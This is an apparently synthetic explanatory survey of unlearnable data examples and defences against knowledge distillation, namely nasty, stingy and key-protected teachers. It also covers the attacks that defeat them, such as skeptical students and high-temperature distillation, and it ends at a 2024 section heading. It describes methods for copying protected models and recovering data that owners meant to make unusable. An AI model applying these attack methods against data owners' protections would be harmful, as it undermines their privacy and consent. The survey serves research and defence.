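# Distilling from an authorised model to get past data protection, and the training losses meant to stop it

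## Protected data, an authorised network and a student that copies it

Unlearnable examples are training data, usually images, to which the owner has added noise too faint for people to notice. A neural network trained on them in the ordinary way gets most clean images wrong. The aim is to let people publish pictures without making them useful for training. However, the noise also prevents the owner's partners from training on the images. In *Ungeneralizable Examples*, Ye and Wang (2024) proposed a version that only a network chosen in advance by the owner can learn from. They call such data ungeneralizable examples, or UGEs.

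Suppose a hospital wants a research partner to train on its scans. It settles on the architecture and starting weights of the partner's network, alters the scans so that only this network can learn from them, and publishes the altered scans. Ye and Wang call the hospital the protector, the partner's network the authorised network, and anyone who trains a network on the published scans without permission a hacker. A hacker who has only the scans and their diagnoses should end up with a network that is close to useless. But a hacker who also obtains the partner's trained network can run every published scan through it, record the outputs, and train a new network to reproduce them. How much of what the alteration hid can the hacker recover this way, and can the protector prevent it?

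When the protector took no precaution against copying, a hacker who copied the authorised network recovered part of the lost accuracy in the published tests, usually more than half. Adding a training term called the undistillation loss made the copies far less accurate in Ye and Wang's own experiments. However, they tested only one basic form of copying, so there is little evidence that the loss would stop a determined hacker.

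The harm can extend beyond the published images. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who trains a classifier on Facebook portraits and then runs it on a hospital's database of patient records with photographs.

### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier takes in an image and puts out one number for each class. These raw scores (also called logits) can have any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score $z_i$ and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

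$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training then needs a measure of how wrong these probabilities are, usually the cross-entropy loss, $-\log q_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is 0.02 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, and 4.6 when it gives it 0.01. Training doesn't use the number of mistakes because slight changes in the weights rarely change that number, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as UC Berkeley's course slides *02 softmax regression* point out.

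The gradient of this loss is $q_y - 1$ for the correct class and $q_i$ for every other class. Training works backwards from these values to each weight in the network and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. When $q_y$ is close to 1, all of these values are close to zero and the weights barely change, so the network learns almost nothing more from the image, regardless of why it already gets it right.

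Most of the relevant experiments use three public sets of small photographs:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.
- CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, but in 100 classes, according to the catalogue entry in TIB's *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024).
- TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 by 64 colour images, with 500 training images in each class, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*.

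Random guessing gives 10%, 1% and 0.5% accuracy on the three datasets, respectively. None of them contains medical scans, so the hospital example is only an illustration.

### Error-minimising noise and the shortcut

A protector who wants to ruin a stranger's network could look directly for the noise that does it: the noise for which a network, once trained on the noisy images, has the highest possible loss on clean ones. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, note that this problem is intractable for deep networks, and that earlier methods only approximate it. Hanxun Huang and colleagues took a simpler route in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). They looked for noise that makes the training loss as *low* as possible, and called it error-minimising noise:

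$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label and $\delta_i$ is the noise added to it. The network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, is a stand-in that the protector trains only to make the noise, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the noise faint. It is usually 8/255, so no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

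The protector alternates between the two minimisations, which both lower the loss. The stand-in network starts from random weights and trains for a few steps on the noisy images. The protector then freezes it and adjusts the noise on each image, within the bound, to lower the loss further. The two steps repeat until the stand-in network fits the noisy images to a preset standard. Yu and colleagues describe rounds of 100 updates to the network followed by 20 updates to the noise on every image, for a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Making the noise took them more than 28,000 seconds on one graphics processor.

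In Yu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, reached 94.69% test accuracy after training on the original images and 19.93% after training on the noisy ones. The second figure depends on the set-up. For the same kind of noise, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured 24.82% in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, while Ye and Wang list 13.20%.

A hacker's network trained on the protected images learns the noise. It starts from random weights with a high loss and changes a great deal during training, so the method's original motivation, that a loss of zero leaves the network with nothing to learn, cannot be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues separated the noise from the images, gave each piece of noise the label of its image, and fitted a linear model, one of the simplest classifiers. It reached 100% training accuracy on the noise and 49.9% on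 the clean images. The noise is therefore a shortcut, an easy pattern that predicts the label. Once a network can classify the noise, its loss is close to zero, and so is the gradient it would need to learn the content of the images. The network then fails on clean test images because they do not contain the noise.

This finding left open whether the simplicity of the noise caused the effect or only accompanied it. So Yu and colleagues made synthetic noise from random points clustered by class, without looking at any image, and added that instead. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 13.54%, lower than with error-minimising noise, and the new noise took a few seconds to make on one ordinary processor core. Liu and colleagues tested the same explanation differently. They developed their own noise with a linear model, trained a network on images that carried it, and then added the noise from randomly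 chosen training images to clean test images. The network's answer matched the label of the *noise* 96.36% of the time. They found the same tendency with error-minimising noise. They also argue that such noise makes deep networks behave more like linear ones in general, though they infer this indirectly from how sharply accuracy drops after a small hostile change to a test image.

The noise does not remove the content from the pictures. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on altered CIFAR-10 images. For roughly the first three passes through the data, its accuracy on clean test images rose, as in normal training. Then its training accuracy rose sharply and its test accuracy collapsed. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, likewise found that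 networks can learn features from such data that carry over to clean images. The noise spoils training towards the images' labels, but a hacker with access to the authorised network can train towards that network's outputs instead.

### Knowledge distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed distillation for the harmless purpose of transferring what a large network, or a group of networks, had learned to a small one that takes little computation to run. The network that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one that copies them is the student. The student copies the teacher's outputs on a set of inputs called the transfer set, which can be the teacher's own training data or other data and needs no labels.

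The student trains on soft labels, which are the probabilities the teacher gives to every class for an input. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good network shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Such ratios reflect how the teacher generalises, and an ordinary label omits them because it names only the correct class.

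In practice the small probabilities are often so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the raw scores by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the partner's network looks at a chest X-ray and gives a raw score of 8 to pneumonia, 4 to tuberculosis and 0 to a broken rib. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 2981, 54.6 and 1, which add up to 3036.6. At temperature 4 the scores become 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, with a sum of 11.11. Dividing each exponential by its sum gives:

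| Temperature | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Broken rib |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The order of the classes stays the same, but at temperature 4 the two wrong answers together get a third of the probability and have a real effect on the student. Much higher temperatures flatten the probabilities further, and at 20 the same scores give 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, used a temperature of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and Ye and Wang kept these values.

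To compare the student's probabilities $q$ with the teacher's probabilities $p$, most later work uses the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. Hinton and colleagues use the cross-entropy between $p$ and $q$, which trains the student identically because, with a fixed teacher, it differs from the KL divergence only by a constant. Suppose a student gives the X-ray scores of 8 for pneumonia, 0 for tuberculosis and 4 for a broken rib, swapping the teacher's last two scores. Its cross-entropy loss against the label is 0.018, the same as the teacher's, but the KL divergence between them is 0.07 at temperature 1 and 0.15 at temperature 4.

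The full loss that Ma and colleagues give as standard combines the two kinds of target:

$$\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the teacher counts relative to the labels. The gradient of the KL term with respect to one of the student's raw scores is $(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)})/T$. At high temperatures, the difference in the brackets shrinks roughly as $1/T$, so the whole gradient shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$. Multiplying by $T^2$ offsets this and keeps the balance between teacher and labels about the same when the temperature changes. In the high-temperature limit, if the scores average zero for each input, distillation amounts to matching the student's raw scores to the teacher's.

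Hinton and colleagues usually got their best results with a fairly low weight on the labels. The hacker in Ye and Wang's experiments drops the labels and trains on the KL term alone. That seems sensible for an attacker, since the noise is meant to defeat training towards the labels of altered images.

Early experiments suggest that a student can learn a lot from its teacher even when the transfer set is incomplete. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student, which had never seen a 3, got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong. After they corrected a single number, its bias against that class, it got only 14 wrong. With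 a transfer set of only 7s and 8s, and a similar correction, the error rate over all ten digits was 13.2%. The teacher in these experiments had learned from clean data, and nobody had tried to stop the copying. Still, someone protecting data cannot assume that a student learns only what it could have learned from the labels in the transfer set.

### What the hacker may hold

The severity of the attack depends on what the hacker has access to. This access differs between papers, and results from one setting do not carry over to another. Four kinds of access matter, and a hacker can have several at once.

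- **Altered images only.** This is the setting of most work on unlearnable examples. Liu and colleagues, for instance, assume a hacker who has all the altered images with their labels but neither the originals nor the noise. Even this hacker has options. When Liu and colleagues turned the images to greyscale during training, accuracy with error-minimising noise went from 24.82% to 89.15%. Heavy JPEG compression (quality 10) brought it to 80.94%, against 83.90% for clean images compressed in the same way. Other kinds of noise stand up better to these treatments. With Liu and colleagues' own noise, greyscale training gave 17.01%.

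- **Query access to the authorised network.** The hacker can send in images and read the outputs, as with an online service, but cannot look inside. Ma and colleagues warn that this is enough to clone a network. If the service returns all the class probabilities with enough decimal places, the hacker can take their logarithms, which gives the raw scores up to a constant, and work out the soft labels at any temperature. If it returns only the name of the top class there are no soft labels to copy, although the hacker still gets the network's answer for every input.

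- **The authorised network's weights.** Ye and Wang assume that hackers have the network's architecture and parameters as well as the altered images. The trained weights give the hacker soft labels for any input, without limit. The starting weights may serve almost as well, because the altered images let exactly this network learn and the hacker can train it without the partner's help. Somebody who holds the trained network could of course simply use it. Copying is for a hacker who wants a different architecture or a smaller network. Weights also make it possible to distil without any of the original data: Ma and colleagues cite methods that generate images from a trained network and use those as the transfer set.

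- **Other clean images.** The hacker may have similar pictures from elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' test, fine-tuning a network that had learned from error-minimising noise on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set raised its accuracy from around 10% to nearly 80%, with only small changes to its weights. Clean images can also serve as a transfer set, even without labels, and noise that the protector has put into the published images does not touch them.

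When some of the training images are clean, much of a network's accuracy can come from those images alone. Yu and colleagues' network reached 82.6% accuracy when trained on only a clean 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and 85.2% when they added the other 90% with error-minimising noise. Liu and colleagues attribute the small difference to the gradients for clean and altered images, which they found to be nearly at right angles, so that training on the altered images neither helps nor hinders learning from the clean ones. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) treats the same situation as a failure of the protection, since a network trained on the mixture works well. Both descriptions are accurate. The protector has lost little if the aim was to protect the altered images themselves, but has not succeeded if it was to keep hackers from having a working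 classifier at all.

Some of a distilled student's accuracy might come from the altered images and their labels rather than from the authorised network. The natural baseline is therefore a label-trained student, a network of the same architecture that the hacker trains on the same altered images with the given labels and no teacher. The difference in accuracy between the two students is what distillation adds.

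## 2021 to 2022: teachers trained to mislead students, and students that learned anyway

The undistillation loss grew out of work on protecting networks, which did not involve altering any data. A company that sells access to a classifier risks someone copying it from its answers. In 2021, Ma and colleagues proposed training the classifier to be a "nasty teacher", which keeps its own accuracy but should leave a student that copies its outputs worse than if the student had trained without a teacher. They had in mind both a competitor who has the same training images and a customer who has none of them and can only use the service.

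### The nasty teacher loss

The owner first trains a network in the ordinary way and freezes it. A second network with the same architecture then trains on the same images and labels, and only its weights change. Its loss for each image is

$$-\log q_y^{(1)}\;-\;\omega\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(T)}\,\|\,a^{(T)}\big)$$

where $q$ stands for the new network's probabilities, $a$ for those of the frozen network, and $\omega$ is a weight. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which keeps the new network accurate. The second is the distillation term with its sign reversed, so the new network moves away from the outputs that a normal network would give.

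The weight is 0.005 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on TinyImageNet, but the temperature for both is 20, so multiplying by $T^2$ gives effective weights of 2 and 4. For CIFAR-10, where the temperature is 4, Ma and colleagues report a weight of 0.004 in the main experiments and 0.04 in a later one.

The two terms conflict less than one might expect, because the network can divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes in any way without changing the cross-entropy.

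In the chest X-ray example, the normal scores are 8 for pneumonia, 4 for tuberculosis and 0 for a broken rib. Suppose the new network gives 8, −8 and 6. It still diagnoses pneumonia, with a probability of 0.88, but its cross-entropy rises from 0.018 to 0.127. At temperature 4, it gives 0.62 to pneumonia, 0.01 to tuberculosis and 0.37 to a broken rib, and the KL divergence from the normal outputs is 0.45. If $\omega$ is 0.04, the total loss is −0.16, compared with 0.018 for a network that behaves exactly like the frozen one. A student that copies these outputs learns that this pneumonia looks a lot like a broken rib and hardly at all like tuberculosis.

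The high score for the broken rib is a false peak. With 10 or 100 classes there can be several, and Ma and colleagues did find several. On CIFAR-10 images their normal ResNet-18 gave a single peak, while the nasty one might respond strongly to both "bird" and "dog". The loss does not strictly require false peaks. A network so confident that it puts nearly all its probability on pneumonia even at temperature 4 would also differ from the frozen network, and in the X-ray example its loss would be even lower, at about −0.26. Ma and colleagues observed the false peaks in trained networks and hypothesised that these peaks are what misleads students.

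Later measurements fit the hypothesis. *Adversarial Sparse Teacher* (Yilmaz and Keles, 2024) measured, for two of the CIFAR-100 classes, how widely networks spread their softened probabilities. The normal network's outputs had almost the highest possible entropy, equivalent to an equal choice among nearly all 100 classes. The nasty teacher's average entropy was equivalent to an equal choice among about two classes in one case and about five in the other. *Nasty Adversarial Training* (2026) also describes the probabilities that such training produces as sparse.

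Ma and colleagues also found that the values just before the nasty ResNet-18's last layer separated the classes about as well as in the normal network, and only the final scores had shifted heavily. They concluded that the method mainly changes the weights of the last layer. That is good for accuracy, but it also suggests a weakness when a hacker holds the weights, as in Ye and Wang's setting, because the hacker could copy the nearly normal values from the layer before.

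### How much the students lost

In the main experiments, the student had the full original training set with the correct labels, and its loss gave a weight of 0.9 to the teacher's term and 0.1 to the labels. Training the ResNet-18 teacher to mislead students lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 95.13% to 94.56% on CIFAR-10, from 77.44% to 77.42% on CIFAR-100, and from 58.73% to 57.77% on TinyImageNet. The table gives the students' test accuracy in per cent, with ResNet-18 as the teacher throughout. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 are small networks meant for devices with little computing power, and the two ResNetC networks are simplified ResNets for CIFAR-10.

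| Dataset | Student | Labels only | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain 5-layer network | 86.64 | 87.75 | 82.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNetC-20 | 92.28 | 92.49 | 88.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNetC-32 | 93.04 | 93.31 | 89.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.13 | 95.39 | 93.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17 | 74.24 | 64.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 |
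| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 79.03 | 74.81 |
| TinyImageNet | ShuffleNetV2 | 55.74 | 58.09 | 23.16 |
| TinyImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 51.72 | 55.99 | 1.82 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 58.73 | 61.45 | 44.73 |

On CIFAR-10 the students lost only 1.72 to 4.27 points compared with label training, but on the other two datasets MobileNetV2 learned almost nothing. Ma and colleagues suggest that small networks suffer more because they depend more on the teacher's guidance.

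The standard distillation loss probably also contributes. Its factor of $T^2$ gives the teacher's term a gradient of $\alpha T(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)})$ with respect to each raw score, which at these settings is 18 times the difference in the brackets. The labels' gradient is only 0.1 times the corresponding difference. This does little harm with a normal teacher, because the difference between teacher and student is small at a temperature of 20. False peaks that remain at that temperature make the difference large, and the labels then have almost no effect on the gradient.

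Ma and colleagues varied the student's temperature from 1 to 20 and the teacher's weight from 0.1 to 1. Students of the nasty teacher lost accuracy throughout, and generally lost more at higher temperatures. Giving more weight to the labels helped, but it also meant that the student copied less from the teacher. Students larger than the teacher lost accuracy too. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.12% to 74.28% when it copied a nasty ResNet-18.

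All of these comparisons are with a student trained on labels and clean images. A student that scores below this baseline would have done better without the teacher, which is enough to discourage a competitor with the same data. The teacher's outputs can still be useful to someone without clean images. The ShuffleNetV2 student's 64.49% on CIFAR-100 was below the 71.17% baseline, but it would be a large improvement for a hacker whose label-trained student has mostly learned noise.

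### Copying without any of the original images

A customer with no training images can distil the teacher using generated ones, which is called data-free distillation. Ma and colleagues tested their defence against two versions of it. The first, DAFL, trains a generator network to produce images to which the teacher responds strongly, while the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs on them. The second, DeepInversion, starts from random noise and adjusts it until the teacher recognises it as some class.

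With DAFL, a ResNet-18 reached 92.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.06% on CIFAR-100 when it copied a normal ResNet-34, but only 86.15% and 65.67% when it copied a nasty one. The nasty teacher's own accuracy was less than a point below the normal teacher's on each dataset. With DeepInversion, Ma and colleagues compared only the generated images. Those from the normal network looked realistic, while those from the nasty one contained distorted noise and sometimes features of the wrong class.

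Ma and colleagues present the drops of 6.34 and 5.39 points as a success for the defence, but a student that had never seen a real photograph or a true label still classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, even though the teacher's owner had trained it to prevent this. They say the student has access only to the teacher's probabilities, but training the image generator also requires gradients through the teacher. The test therefore fits a hacker who holds the weights better than one who can only send queries.

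### Skeptical Student: keeping the teacher away from the final layer

The first reply came within the year. Kundu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, changed the structure of the student. (They thought "defensive teacher" a fairer name for a network that is only guarding its owner's secrets, but kept the established term.)

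A ResNet processes an image through four blocks of layers and classifies it after the last one. Kundu and colleagues added a small extra classifier after an earlier block and applied the loss term for matching the teacher only there, while the final classifier trained on the labels. The earlier they placed the extra classifier, the less the teacher influenced the student. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 distilled from a nasty ResNet-50 in the usual way reached 72.47% accuracy. With the extra classifier after the first block, it reached 77.19%, close to the 77.55% from training on labels alone. The extra classifier also weakened a good teacher's influence, which could lower the student's accuracy by up to 1.56 points.

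The full method, called a skeptical student, applies the teacher's loss term at a small classifier after the second block. It adds another small classifier after the third block, which learns from the labels and from the student's own final outputs. Learning from its own outputs, called self-distillation, is meant to make up for the help the student no longer gets from the teacher. The total loss is the equally weighted sum of the loss at the first small classifier, the self-distillation loss and the cross-entropy at the final classifier. The hacker can remove both small classifiers after training.

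The student again had all the training images with their correct labels, and saw only the teacher's final outputs. With a nasty ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-100, a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy rose from 7.13% with ordinary copying to 66.62% with the new method. On TinyImageNet, MobileNetV2 rose from 4.81% to 54.74%, and a ResNet-18 student rose from 53.60% to 65.76%.

These are large improvements over the failed copies, but weaker evidence that the students gained knowledge from the teacher, because label training alone gave 69.24%, 57.01% and 63.07% in the same three cases. With full data, the skeptical student beat label training in six of the twelve teacher-student pairs that Kundu and colleagues tested, once by only 0.01 points. Self-distillation can also improve a network without an outside teacher, so even these gains may not have come from the nasty teacher. For the most part, the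 method seems to have worked by letting the student learn from good labels despite a bad teacher, which a hacker with altered images could not rely on.

The data-free test is more informative because the student has no labels. The skeptical student's extra classifier learns from the teacher's outputs on generated images, and its final classifier learns from the extra one. When students could also match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image its inner layers respond most, a skeptical ResNet-18 reached 86.14% on CIFAR-10 from a nasty ResNet-50, while an ordinary student reached 80.34%. With the outputs alone, the skeptical student reached 79.93% and the ordinary student 20.95%. The ordinary student did about as badly with a normal teacher (22.08%), so the defence did not cause its low score. The skeptical student reached 80.71% from the normal teacher, less than a point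 more than from the nasty one, so the nasty training gave almost no protection in that setting.

Kundu and colleagues also tested whether a hacker could remove the false peaks by training a second student on the first. It didn't work with ordinary students. A second ResNet-18 trained on the ResNet-18 that had reached 72.47% from the nasty ResNet-50 reached only 70.99%. When the first student was a skeptical student, the second reached 79.22%.

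### Reading the scrambled scores

Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, worked on the teacher's outputs and left the student's structure unchanged. They saw two problems for a student in those outputs. A few wrong classes look almost as likely as the right one, and most of the others have scores so low that the student learns nothing about them.

Their first method, high-temperature composition, deals with both by using a much higher temperature, typically 50 or more, and then mixing the true label back in:

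$$y_{\text{net}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,q^{(T)}_{\text{nasty}}$$

Here $y$ is the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the nasty X-ray scores of 8, −8 and 6, the outputs at temperature 4 were 0.62, 0.01 and 0.37. At temperature 50 they become 0.37, 0.27 and 0.36. Mixing in a tenth of the label gives 0.43 for pneumonia, 0.24 for tuberculosis and 0.32 for a broken rib. The correct class is now clearly the highest, and tuberculosis is no longer close to zero. The broken rib is still ahead of tuberculosis, because changing the temperature never changes the order of the classes. The method shrinks a false peak without correcting it, and gives the student access to the differences among all the classes that had been close to zero.

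They also multiplied the teacher's term by a value they chose (1, 5, 10 or 50) instead of the usual $T^2$, which would be 2,500 at a temperature of 50.

The second method, a sequence of contrastive models, uses the nasty teacher loss to get past the nasty teacher's protection. The hacker treats the nasty teacher as the frozen network and trains a new network to be accurate but different from it. A third network then trains to differ from the second, and so on, up to four networks in all. Each network has its own false peaks, so combining their outputs weakens those peaks and keeps the relationships that several networks share. The hacker then trains the student on the combined outputs and the labels.

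The combined outputs were closer than the nasty teacher's to those of the original, unprotected teacher. On CIFAR-10, the KL divergence from the original teacher was 0.44 for the nasty ResNet-18 and 0.25 for the combination. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 14.6 to 5.8, and for a ResNet-50 from 10.5 to 5.3.

The next table gives test accuracies, in per cent, from Jandial and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18 teachers. Each student had the full training set with correct labels. The last three columns are for students of the nasty teacher, including the skeptical student, which Jandial and colleagues ran themselves.

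| Dataset and student | Labels only | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher, ordinary copying | Skeptical student | High temperature | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 89.58 | 89.30 | 31.73 | 90.53 | 90.03 | 90.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ShuffleNetV2 | 91.03 | 91.17 | 79.73 | 91.34 | 91.61 | 91.93 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.90 | 72.75 | 3.15 | 66.89 | 71.01 | 71.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43 | 74.43 | 63.67 | 70.00 | 74.04 | 75.23 |
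| TinyImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 55.69 | 61.00 | 0.85 | 47.37 | 56.28 | 61.01 |
| TinyImageNet, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.30 | 63.45 | 23.78 | 54.78 | 60.46 | 62.09 |

Unlike the skeptical student, both new methods beat label training in every row. In some rows they also beat copying a normal teacher, but that comparison is biased in their favour because Jandial and colleagues searched over many settings for their own methods and kept the settings for the normal teacher fixed.

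Some of the gain may not have come from the nasty teacher. At very high temperatures, the teacher's outputs approach equal probabilities for every class, and the mixture approaches a label with a little probability spread evenly over the wrong answers. Training on such labels, known as label smoothing, can improve a network with no teacher. The sequence method has a more serious problem as an attack, because every network in the sequence after the first trains on the true labels. A hacker who can carry it out can therefore already train accurate networks of the teacher's size, and some of what the student learns must come from those networks. With altered images, only the authorised network could learn properly from the labels.

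Jandial and colleagues partly answered this in smaller experiments. They repeated the high-temperature method without giving the student any labels. On CIFAR-100, a ShuffleNetV2 reached 74.17%, against 64.41% with ordinary copying. On CIFAR-10, the plain network reached 87.48%, against 82.64%. These figures are about as good as those with labels, because a nasty teacher's top class is still nearly always right. When they gave the student only 10% of the training data, the high-temperature method did about 15 points better than ordinary copying. They also added the method to DAFL, which uses no real images, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.79% to 52.96% for MobileNetV2 and from 70.04% to 76.29% for ShuffleNetV2.

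These replies mainly show that scrambled wrong-class scores can still hold usable information. The nasty teacher loss pushes the outputs away from the frozen network's probabilities but doesn't require the new outputs to be uninformative, and the student's owner can transform them before training. Ma and colleagues had tested temperatures up to 20 with the standard loss, while the attack that worked used higher temperatures and a different weighting. The test without labels is the most relevant to protected data because the hacker in Ye and Wang's experiments also trains only on the teacher's outputs. However, Jandial and colleagues used clean images, whereas the hacker's images are not clean.

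A hacker would also have to find the right settings. Jandial and colleagues could compare settings by the resulting students' accuracy on clean images, but someone who has only altered images cannot easily tell which temperature produces the best student.

Jandial and colleagues also used the sequence to build a stronger defence. Its second and third networks have more false peaks than the nasty teacher, so they tried using one of these networks as the teacher. This cut a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy from 79.73% to 73.23% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.16% to 54.00% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 teacher. The teacher's own accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-100 and a little over one on CIFAR-10. A nasty teacher that they stopped training early, at about the same accuracy, did not protect as well, so the loss of accuracy does not explain the effect. They report these figures for ordinary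 copying, not for their own two attacks.

### Stingy Teacher: releasing only a few scores

If false peaks work by making the outputs sparse, the owner could skip the special training. In *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022) take a normal network, keep the scores of its few highest classes and set all the others to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of exactly zero. They call the result a stingy teacher. It loses no accuracy because its top answer never changes.

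Ma and colleagues argue that sparse outputs harm a student even when every released score is genuine, because the student cannot tell the released classes apart. They argue that sparsity is also the main reason the nasty teacher works. Suppose a network for 100 classes gives a raw score of 15 to the right class and 3 to each of the next 19, and releases only these 20 scores. At a temperature of 20, the right class gets a probability of about 0.09, each of the other 19 gets about 0.05, and the remaining 80 get zero. By far the biggest difference in these targets is between the 20 released classes and the rest, so the student learns mainly to recognise the group and much less about which member of it is correct.

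Yilmaz and Keles compared the two defences on CIFAR-100, with the stingy teacher releasing outputs for a fifth of the classes. A ShuffleNetV2 student reached 50.49% accuracy when it copied a stingy ResNet-18, 65.01% when it copied a nasty one, and 72.10% when it was trained on labels. The corresponding figures for a ResNet-18 student were 55.30%, 74.68% and 78.28%. On CIFAR-10, the two small ResNet students also did worse with the stingy teacher than with the nasty one, and the ResNet-18 student did slightly worse. The plain network's accuracy hardly differed between the two.

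The weakness of this defence is that the owner edits the outputs of a normal network, so a hacker who has the weights gets the full scores. When Yilmaz and Keles trained a network to produce sparse outputs itself, most of the protection disappeared, with the ShuffleNetV2 student reaching 68.47% and the ResNet-18 student 77.42%. They did better by training the teacher to imitate the sparse outputs it gives for images with small adversarial changes. The same two students then reached 43.25% and 65.90%, while the teacher lost 1.67 points.

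An attacker who can only send queries still gets the top class from a stingy teacher, and can train on it as an ordinary label. Jandial and colleagues object that customers need the complete set of scores for many uses. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) later tested the two defences in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* and found that each failed against at least one distillation method.

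### Safe Distillation Box: a key for authorised students

A nasty or stingy teacher is equally bad for everybody. An owner might want a partner to be able to distil the network while others cannot. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Distillation Box*, achieve this with a secret key, which is an image of random coloured noise. The partner blends it into each training image in equal parts,

$$\tilde{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa,$$

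where $\kappa$ is the key, and gives the blend to the teacher. The student looks at the normal image and learns to match the teacher's outputs for the blended one. A network that has not trained with the key cannot cope with such images. An ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 classified only 43.94% of them correctly.

The owner trains the teacher with three groups of losses:

- Cross-entropy on both plain and blended images keeps the teacher accurate on both.
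- On plain images, the nasty teacher loss pushes the outputs away from those of a normal network. A further KL term, at temperature 1, keeps them close to the teacher's outputs for the blended image, so that the predictions survive.
- On blended images, the teacher's softened outputs have to match those of a normal network. An extra term lets them vary around that, with the aim of giving the partner's students more to learn from.

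The protection was uneven. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 teacher, a MobileNetV2 student reached 68.92% accuracy when trained on labels alone, 60.83% when copying the teacher without the key and 73.68% with it. Copying a nasty teacher gave only 2.58%, so the new method harmed students without the key far less, in exchange for helping those with it. The teacher's own accuracy fell by about one point on plain images. On CIFAR-10, students without the key generally scored one or two points lower than when trained on labels, though one of the four, ResNetC-32, scored slightly higher.

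Ye and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could get around the key and judged the method robust, but their figures leave some doubt. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on labels alone reached 86.57% accuracy. A student copying the teacher without the key reached 85.15% at the standard temperature of 4. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unsoftened, it reached 87.20%, almost the same as the 87.25% reached with the key at that temperature. Guessing the key did not help, as students using three random keys reached between 83.57% and 85.72%. But the same key works for every image and every partner, so one leak would let anyone learn from the teacher.

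*Safe Distillation Box* combined a distinction between authorised and unauthorised learners with a loss that spoils a teacher's outputs for the unauthorised ones. Jingwen Ye and Xinchao Wang, who were among its authors, later reused both ideas in *Ungeneralizable Examples*, where they moved the loss from a network's weights to the images.

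## 2024: data that only one network can learn from

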